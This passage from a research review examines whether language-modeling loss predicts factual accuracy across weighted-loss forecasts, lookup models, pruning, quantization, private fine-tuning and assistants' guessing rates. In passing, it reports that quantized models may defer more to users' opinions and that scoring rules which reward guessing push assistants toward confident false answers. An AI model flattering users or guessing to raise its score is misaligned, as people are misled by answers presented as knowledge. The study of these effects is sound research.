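*N* is the number of characters, γ is the score from random guessing, and α and β are fitted. The researchers chose the weights using mostly smaller models and tested the predictions on larger ones. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of curve to the unweighted average loss and to answer loss. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from the mean squared errors.

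| Benchmark | Average loss | Answer loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 15.5 | 18.2 | 3.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 16.3 | 18.9 | 6.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 16.4 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 5.6 | 18.2 | 6.7 |

Weighting reduced the error on the three knowledge tests by 63% to 75%. Answer loss did worse than the plain average on every test, which suggests that too many irrelevant words were not the only problem. Ge and colleagues suggest that differences in training data distort the loss on answers, so the same answer loss means different things in different model families. Many of the models were chat models, whose later training could have had a similar effect.

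This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that answer loss on trivia closely follows loss on general text among models trained in much the same way. For such models, answer loss adds little information about which one is better.

The weighted method had an advantage because it could adjust many more numbers to fit the scores. Testing on separate models reduces this concern but does not remove it, since most of the larger models had smaller relatives in the training set. An error of 3.8 points is also too large for some purposes. It could easily change the order of four of the test models, from the Qwen2 and Yi-1.5 families, which scored between 76% and 84% on MMLU.

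Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, focused on ranking. They had three strong models write solutions to benchmark questions, then measured how well 18 other models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, predicted the last 1,000 tokens of each solution. They combined ten statistics $m_t$ with eight sets of weights $w_t$, which makes 80 scores of the form

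$$\frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

One statistic is the highest probability the model gives to any token minus the probability it gives to the solution's token. This is a version of the answer margin with the sign reversed. In the made-up example, it would be 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 at the later checkpoint. Other statistics record whether the solution's token ranks first or how uncertain the model is. The weights can favor rare tokens.

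The researchers learned how to combine the scores on four benchmarks and tested the combination on two others, repeating this for every possible held-out pair. The table shows rank correlations with accuracy on three tests that require both knowledge and reasoning.

| | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on web pages | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Weighted loss on solutions (rBridge) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
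| Best single score from the other benchmarks | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Linear combination of the 80 scores | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

rBridge is an earlier method that gives more weight to tokens that the solution's author model found likely. Over all six benchmarks its average correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss, so moving to relevant text and weighting the tokens was not enough by itself. The single score that the selection procedure chose most often was the share of tokens on which the model's first choice matched the solution, with more weight on rare tokens. This score, unlike a loss, depends on whether a rival ranks higher.

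These correlations are uncertain because they cover only 18 models, and the final rankings included the models used to choose the combination. The solutions also address the same questions as the test. The method therefore shows that token probabilities contain enough information to rank models well, but not that someone could extract it from ordinary validation text. None of the tests measures how often a model makes false statements when it could decline to answer.

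### True answers that rank too low

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *PretrainRL* that rivals matter. They had models produce several of their most likely answers to each question and recorded the hit rate, the share of questions with a correct answer anywhere on the list. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B had a hit rate of 31.6% but an accuracy of only 13.1%. Llama 3 8B had a hit rate of 48.7% and an accuracy of 23.7%. Often the true answer was among the likely candidates but a false one ranked higher.

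Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to imbalanced training text. If statements that brand A's shoes are red are a thousand times as common as statements that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to complete "shoes are" with "red" for both brands. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring how often the training text states each fact. A hit also does not prove that a model learned the fact, because a list of common answers will sometimes include the right one by chance.

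Their remedy lowers the probability of the false rivals as well as raising that of the truth. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. If $m$ is the log probability of the true answer minus that of the chosen false one, and $m_0$ is the same difference before training, the method minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(b\,(m-m_0)\bigr)$$

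where *b* sets its strength. This trains the model directly on the margin. However, the margin can also grow if both answers become less likely and the false one falls further. DPO alone reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA to 9.7%, so Liu and colleagues combined it with ordinary next-token loss on the true statements.

| Qwen3-4B | PopQA accuracy | PopQA hit rate | Wikidata accuracy | Wikidata hit rate |
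|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary continued pretraining | 30.0% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 66.4% | 46.2% | 79.0% |

The result is clearest on the Wikidata questions, where PretrainRL and ordinary training had almost the same hit rate but PretrainRL's accuracy was 8.8 points higher. PretrainRL apparently ranked true answers first more often without including them in more lists.

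The same questions also show that a model can answer correctly while giving the correct answer a low probability. During ordinary training, the average probability of the correct answers on the lists fell from 4.4% to 2.6% while accuracy rose by 17 points. The two averages cover different questions, because more lists contained a correct answer after training, so the fall may not reflect a change on any given question. Still, an answer with a probability of a few percent can rank first if the model spreads the rest over many other answers.

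In a comparison run with Llama 3 8B, accuracy was slightly higher than the hit rate, which would be impossible if both came from the same lists. The two measures must have used answers generated in different ways, so the gap between them is only a rough count of true answers that ranked too low.

### Models that look facts up

Another way to separate facts from the rest of language is to build a model that does not have to memorize them. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) trained small models on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A program had marked facts in this text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, stored 54.6 million of them in a database, and inserted a lookup before each one. When the trained model writes, it produces a query such as "Napoleon, birth date" and continues from the value the database returns.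 Later work calls these limited memory language models.

During training, the loss skips the returned values. If $M$ is the set of their positions, the model minimizes

$$-\sum_{t\notin M}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model thus gets no direct reward for predicting a value from memory. But this also makes its perplexity hard to compare with that of a standard model, because its text contains extra tokens and the database supplies some of the information. Zhao and colleagues therefore report three versions:

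- Static perplexity assumes that every lookup is correct and leaves the lookup tokens out of the calculation.
- Dynamic perplexity also leaves them out, but uses the values that the model's own queries return, including wrong ones.
- Normalized perplexity includes the cost of writing the queries but not the returned values, and divides by the number of tokens in the original text.

Suppose a standard model's loss is 1 nat on each of nine ordinary tokens in a sentence and 3 nats on a tenth token, the name of a city. Its perplexity is $e^{12/10}$, or 3.32. If a correct lookup reduces the loss on the city to 0.1 nats, static perplexity is 2.48. Adding a loss of 1.5 nats for writing the query gives a normalized perplexity of 2.89. But if the query returns the wrong city and the loss on the correct one rises to 6 nats, dynamic perplexity is 4.48, which is worse than without a lookup.

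The lookup models had lower perplexity than standard models of the same size in all three versions. Dynamic perplexity was 1.98 points lower on average. The table shows results from two tests of factual accuracy. FActScore measures factual precision in biographies, and T-REx measures how well models complete short factual statements.

| Model design | FActScore, standard | FActScore, with lookup | T-REx, standard | T-REx, with lookup |
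|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10.7% | 20.6% | 41.2% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 10.1% | 30.6% | 46.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4% | 23.9% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 14.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% | 58.1% |

Meta's Llama 2 7B, about 18 times as large as the largest of these models, scored 34.0% and 60.5%. The lookup models did not gain precision by writing less. At 382 million parameters, claims per biography rose from 32.4 to 33.7. Without FActScore's penalty for short answers, this works out to roughly 11 supported claims, up from 5, and about 23 unsupported ones, down from 27, so most claims were still unsupported even with access to a database.

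Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, replaced the written queries with vectors, lists of numbers that the model produces internally, and let the database store any short piece of text. They measured perplexity on 1,000 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, because the database probably covers their facts in different words. Their model had lower static and dynamic perplexity than standard models. With 360 million parameters, it also had lower perplexity than SmolLM2-360M, which was trained on 40 times as much text.

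The model had higher factual precision than standard models and the earlier lookup design. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, two much larger but older models. These scores reflect success at looking facts up rather than recalling them, so they do not suggest that a model of this size stores as many facts as Claude.

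### How much of ordinary loss comes from facts

The lookup models allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss on Wikipedia comes from remembering facts. A reduction of 1.98 points in perplexity is 0.22 nats per token (about 10% of the total loss) if the standard model starts at a perplexity of 10, and 0.10 nats (about 3%) if it starts at 20. In the same experiments, the share of supported claims roughly doubled or tripled. It therefore seems that factual precision depends largely on stored facts, which account for only a small part of the loss.

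The estimate could be too low because some lookups fail and the database covers only facts that fit its simple format. It could also be too high, since a model that does not have to memorize names may have more capacity for ordinary English, and some of the drop in loss could then come from other words. The share is probably lower on a typical validation set, because Wikipedia contains more names and dates than most text.

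Loss could also be misleading for a lookup model if one measured it without the database. The model would probably have a high loss on names and dates, because its training did little to make it memorize them, yet with the database it makes a higher share of true claims than a standard model of the same size.

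## Compressed, fine-tuned and released models

Most people use language models that developers have changed after pretraining, by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, fine-tuning them on private documents or training them to act as assistants. Compression can remove some factual recall before perplexity rises noticeably, though severe damage usually affects both. The number of false statements a released assistant makes depends strongly on when it declines to answer, and pretraining loss gives little information about that.

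### How pruning and quantization work

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it uses to compute its predictions. Pruning sets some of them to zero. A pruned model's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero, not the share of inactive experts. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. The newer methods SparseGPT and Wanda also run sample text through the model to find the weights that matter least to its predictions. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16.

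Loss should be a good predictor of factual errors when a compressed model is compared with the original. The two have the same tokenizer, architecture and training data, so differences in these cannot distort the comparison. Developers of compression methods have relied mainly on perplexity to show that their methods do little harm.

### Facts lost at low sparsity

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, gave the first strong warning against this practice. They compressed Vicuna, a family of chat models based on Meta's LLaMA, and tested the results on LLM-KICK, their collection of existing benchmarks. With the newer pruning methods, perplexity did not change significantly until sparsity reached 45% to 60%, but performance on some tests fell at only 25% to 30%.

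The test closest to factual recall was FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer in their own words. Several pruning methods preserved the score at 20% to 25% sparsity, but all of them failed by 30% to 35%. A method failed if the model lost more than 5% of its original score, so a model that used to answer 60% of the questions would fail by scoring below 57%. The first failures were small, but scores dropped steeply as sparsity increased further. Quantization to 8 bits, which many developers consider safe, lowered the score by about 8% to 10% of its original value.

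Pruned models did much better when the prompt contained the answer. Given relevant documents, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna stayed within 5% of its original TriviaQA score up to about 40% sparsity, and the 13-billion-parameter model up to about 50%. Pruning apparently damaged the models' memory for facts before it damaged their ability to read and write. This would explain a small change in perplexity, since most words in a text do not depend on a memorized fact.

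However, Jaiswal and colleagues set a threshold of 5% for accuracy but none for perplexity. They called the increase in perplexity marginal in comparison with magnitude pruning, which does far more harm. Small changes in perplexity can matter. Chinchilla's perplexity on Wikipedia articles was only about 8% lower than Gopher's, yet the two models differed greatly on TruthfulQA. A rise of that size could easily look flat next to the curve for magnitude pruning.

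### Knowledge that seems to survive pruning

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) reported nearly the opposite pattern in *UNICOMP*. When they removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning tests. They call this a "knowledge bias" and also found it with other models and compression methods.

The table shows results for five versions of the model. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The knowledge score includes MMLU, and the reasoning score includes GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

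| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 5.61 | 61.4% | 76.8% |
| Quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ | 5.75 | 61.4% | 71.6% |
| Quantized to 4 bits with AWQ | 6.14 | 61.2% | 73.3% |
| Half the weights removed with SparseGPT | 7.73 | 48.3% | 36.9% |
| Half the weights removed with Wanda | 8.61 | 40.6% | 19.5% |

Perplexity was a good guide to MMLU accuracy here. It separated the quantized versions, whose MMLU scores hardly changed, from the pruned ones, and it correctly ranked SparseGPT above Wanda. Wanda raised the loss by 0.43 nats per token, which is large relative to the differences in the comparisons between models. The perplexities may come from the base version of Llama and the accuracies from its chat version, so the two may not correspond exactly.

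The damage also depends on the model. The same pruning reduced the MMLU score of Qwen2.5 7B only from 71.8% to 67.0%.

### Whether the question format explains the conflict

The knowledge score uses only multiple-choice tests, whereas the models had to write out their answers to the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH-500. This difference makes knowledge look more robust for two reasons.

A model can score points on multiple-choice tests by guessing. Random answers to MMLU would score 25%, so the uncompressed Llama model was 36.4 points above chance and the version pruned with Wanda was 15.6 points above it. By this measure, the pruned model kept 43% of its MMLU performance rather than 66%. The same correction reduces the overall knowledge score from 84% to about 72%. It also lowers the reasoning score, because the pruned model did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, the only multiple-choice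 test in that group. Guessing therefore does not explain the gap between knowledge and reasoning. But guessing does hide how much the model lost on MMLU, which depends more on learned facts than HellaSwag and the other common-sense tests in the knowledge score do.

The other reason is that a multiple-choice test includes only a few of the possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the true city a probability of 0.30, the most likely false city on the list 0.10, and a city not on the list 0.25. After pruning, these fall to 0.15, 0.08 and 0.20. The model still picks the true city from the list, but when it answers in its own words, it now names the unlisted city.

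Results from LLM-KICK suggest that test format matters in practice. MMLU scores fell less abruptly than FreebaseQA scores as sparsity increased, which Jaiswal and colleagues attribute to models choosing an answer on MMLU but generating one on FreebaseQA. However, the two tests also cover different material, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of format. The comparison by von Rad and colleagues does not isolate it either, because the knowledge tests differ from most of the reasoning tests in both format and subject. To measure the effect of format, researchers would have to ask the same pruned model the same questions in both formats.

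Errors also compound in multi-step problems. If a pruned model gets each step right 90% of the time and needs ten correct steps, it will solve only 35% of the problems. A small loss of accuracy on each step could therefore make a model do very badly on GSM8K.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Factual recall starts to decline at moderate sparsity, multiple-choice tests make the decline look smaller, and multi-step reasoning can decline even faster. It remains uncertain whether perplexity gives enough warning of the early losses, at 25% to 35% sparsity. The newer results cannot settle this because the researchers removed half the weights from every pruned model in their main comparison.

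### Sample text and truthfulness

The text used to decide which weights to prune also affects what the model forgets. SparseGPT normally uses a sample of web pages. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55.0% and its MMLU score from 48.3% to 56.9%, with the same share of weights removed. The sample included science questions from the training set of ARC but none from MMLU. Preserving a model's predictions on ordinary web text is therefore not always the best way to preserve its knowledge.

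The two 4-bit quantized versions kept practically all of their knowledge score but only 91% to 93% of their truthfulness score, although GPTQ raised language modeling loss by only about 0.02 nats per token. The truthfulness score combines questions answered from memory, checks of false claims, TruthfulQA and tests of whether a model gives in to a user's opinion. Part of the decline may be chance, since most of these tests have between 100 and 350 questions, and some of it may reflect more deference to users rather than more factual errors.

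### Fine-tuning with privacy protection

Hospitals and law firms may want to fine-tune a model on documents that it must not reveal. Differentially private training limits what the model can learn from any one example by capping that example's effect on each update and adding random noise. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection and more noise.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how differential privacy affects factual precision. They fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 articles about AI and 231 about science were too new to have been in the model's original training data. The model then wrote articles from the titles alone, and the researchers used FActScore to measure the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

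| GPT-J-6B | Precision, AI articles | Precision, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lowered precision by 2.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. For ε = 16 on AI articles, the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared topics instead of individual responses. Human raters also found fewer supported claims in the private model's articles. The private models made things up about what they had failed to learn, rather than just writing less about it. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both described a video game and repeated invented details about it across several articles.

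### Low perplexity on the model's own text

The private model with ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one on science topics, despite its lower precision. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that perplexity is not a proxy for factual accuracy. But they appear to have measured the perplexity of articles the models generated, not of articles written by people. If so, the result does not show that a model with lower language modeling loss made more errors.

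Bland text easily achieves low output perplexity. One of the private models wrote that the AlphaEvolve game had two types of enemies, which is a predictable sentence but a false one. The models also generated text at a low temperature, which favors the likeliest tokens.

Other measurements in the paper suggest that ordinary loss might have favored the model with higher precision. On the new AI and science articles, the private models spread their probability over more tokens than the ordinary model did, which would probably give them a higher loss, consistent with their lower precision.

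Training loss was less useful. It fell steadily with ε = 8, but precision on AI topics ended up no higher than before fine-tuning. The new articles made up less than 2% of the fine-tuning collection, and the other 20,000 were probably in GPT-J's original training data. The average loss could therefore fall as the model learned the articles' format and style, even if it learned hardly anything about the new topics.

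Private training affects rare facts most, and an experiment by Ramesh and colleagues shows why. They trained GPT-2 on facts about fictional countries, such as the name of a country's capital. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise at ε = 13 or lower, it did not learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. Text about private individuals rarely repeats a fact that often.

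### Why the loss of released assistants is seldom known

Outsiders don't know the pretraining loss of most commercial assistants, because companies treat the details of training as trade secrets. For example, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. A single published loss would be of little use without other models' losses on the same text.

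Outsiders usually cannot measure the loss themselves either. They would need the probability the model assigns to every token of a text they choose, but chat services return generated text, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens. Even with full access to an assistant, outsiders could measure only its loss after later training, not its loss at the end of pretraining. Later training makes a model answer questions instead of continuing a web page, so it can raise the loss on ordinary text while making the model more useful.

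### How later training changes guessing

After pretraining, developers typically train a model on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, which makes responses with high scores more likely. The scoring rule determines when guessing pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

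$$p-k(1-p)$$

This is positive when *p* is greater than $k/(1+k)$. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess, even with a 1% chance of being right. If the penalty is 1 point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of half a point lowers the threshold to 33%.

Two developers could therefore start from the same pretrained model, with the same loss and knowledge, and release assistants that make very different numbers of false statements. Jackson and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing and so encourage overconfidence during later training. This follows from the scoring rule if developers train toward such benchmarks, but Jackson and colleagues tested finished models, which cannot show how much each company did so.

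### GPT-4.5 as a case for more pretraining

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as evidence that pretraining on a larger scale reduces factual errors. *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, the model answered 62.5% correctly and 37.1% wrongly, compared with 38.2% and 61.8% for GPT-4o.

This is a large improvement in recall, but the two percentages for GPT-4.5 add up to 99.6%, so it almost never declined to answer. Its guessing rate was about 99%, nearly the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 made fewer false statements because it recalled more answers, not because it was better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. The "hallucination rate" in OpenAI's announcement is much lower than the guessing rate because it is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

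The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from a lower loss, because OpenAI published no pretraining losses for the two models and changed more than the scale of training. OpenAI also built SimpleQA mostly from questions that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 got wrong, which put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

The error rates companies report for their own models are generally hard to compare. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first posted a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. It also changed the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

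### Recall and guessing on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, provides an outside comparison. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on many companies' models to make sure they were hard. In the prompt, the researchers tell models that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer, so pressure to answer does not fully explain a high guessing rate.

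The models in the table were tested on the original questions, except for Claude Fable 5.2, which was tested on a revised version. The last column and the guessing rates of the two Fable models are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Factual recall | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49% |
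| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | 57% | 12% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same recall, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half their recall and gave far fewer wrong answers than either. Fable 5.1, whose results come from a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, had a much higher guessing rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gave fewer wrong answers because its recall was far higher.

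Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 still had higher recall and a lower guessing rate than its predecessor, so models can improve on both at once.

Other leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported guessing rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

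With a guessing rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. But Argon must also have known fewer answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), the lowest of which is 64. At its guessing rate, Argon would have exceeded that score if it had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

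### Model size, recall and guessing

Jackson and colleagues found a clear relationship between size and recall among models whose parameters are public. Larger models did not consistently guess less, and size alone did not predict the net score. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its guessing rate was only 51%. When announcing the test, Jackson and colleagues suggested that Grok 4's high recall may come from its size, which Elon Musk had given as 3 trillion parameters, and from the computing power used to pretrain it.

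Some of the lowest guessing rates belong to very small models. LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8% on the revised questions, and MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1% in the September ranking. Neither result implies much knowledge. A model that answered 5% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 8% would answer 7.6% incorrectly, so most of its answers would be false.

These results are consistent with a link between loss and recall, since larger models usually have lower loss. They cannot confirm it, because Artificial Analysis did not measure loss.

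Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 11% at high effort in the October post and 4% at medium effort on the page for the revised test. The effort setting changes how much a model reasons before it answers, but not how well it learned to predict text in pretraining. Unless a difference in the questions explains the gap, something other than pretraining affects how often the model guesses.

Models with public parameters would allow a more direct test. Many developers release both a pretrained model and the assistant made from it, so researchers could measure the pretrained models' loss on the same documents and compare it with how often the assistants answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline. To separate the effect of loss from that of later training, they would also have to give pretrained models with different losses the same later training.
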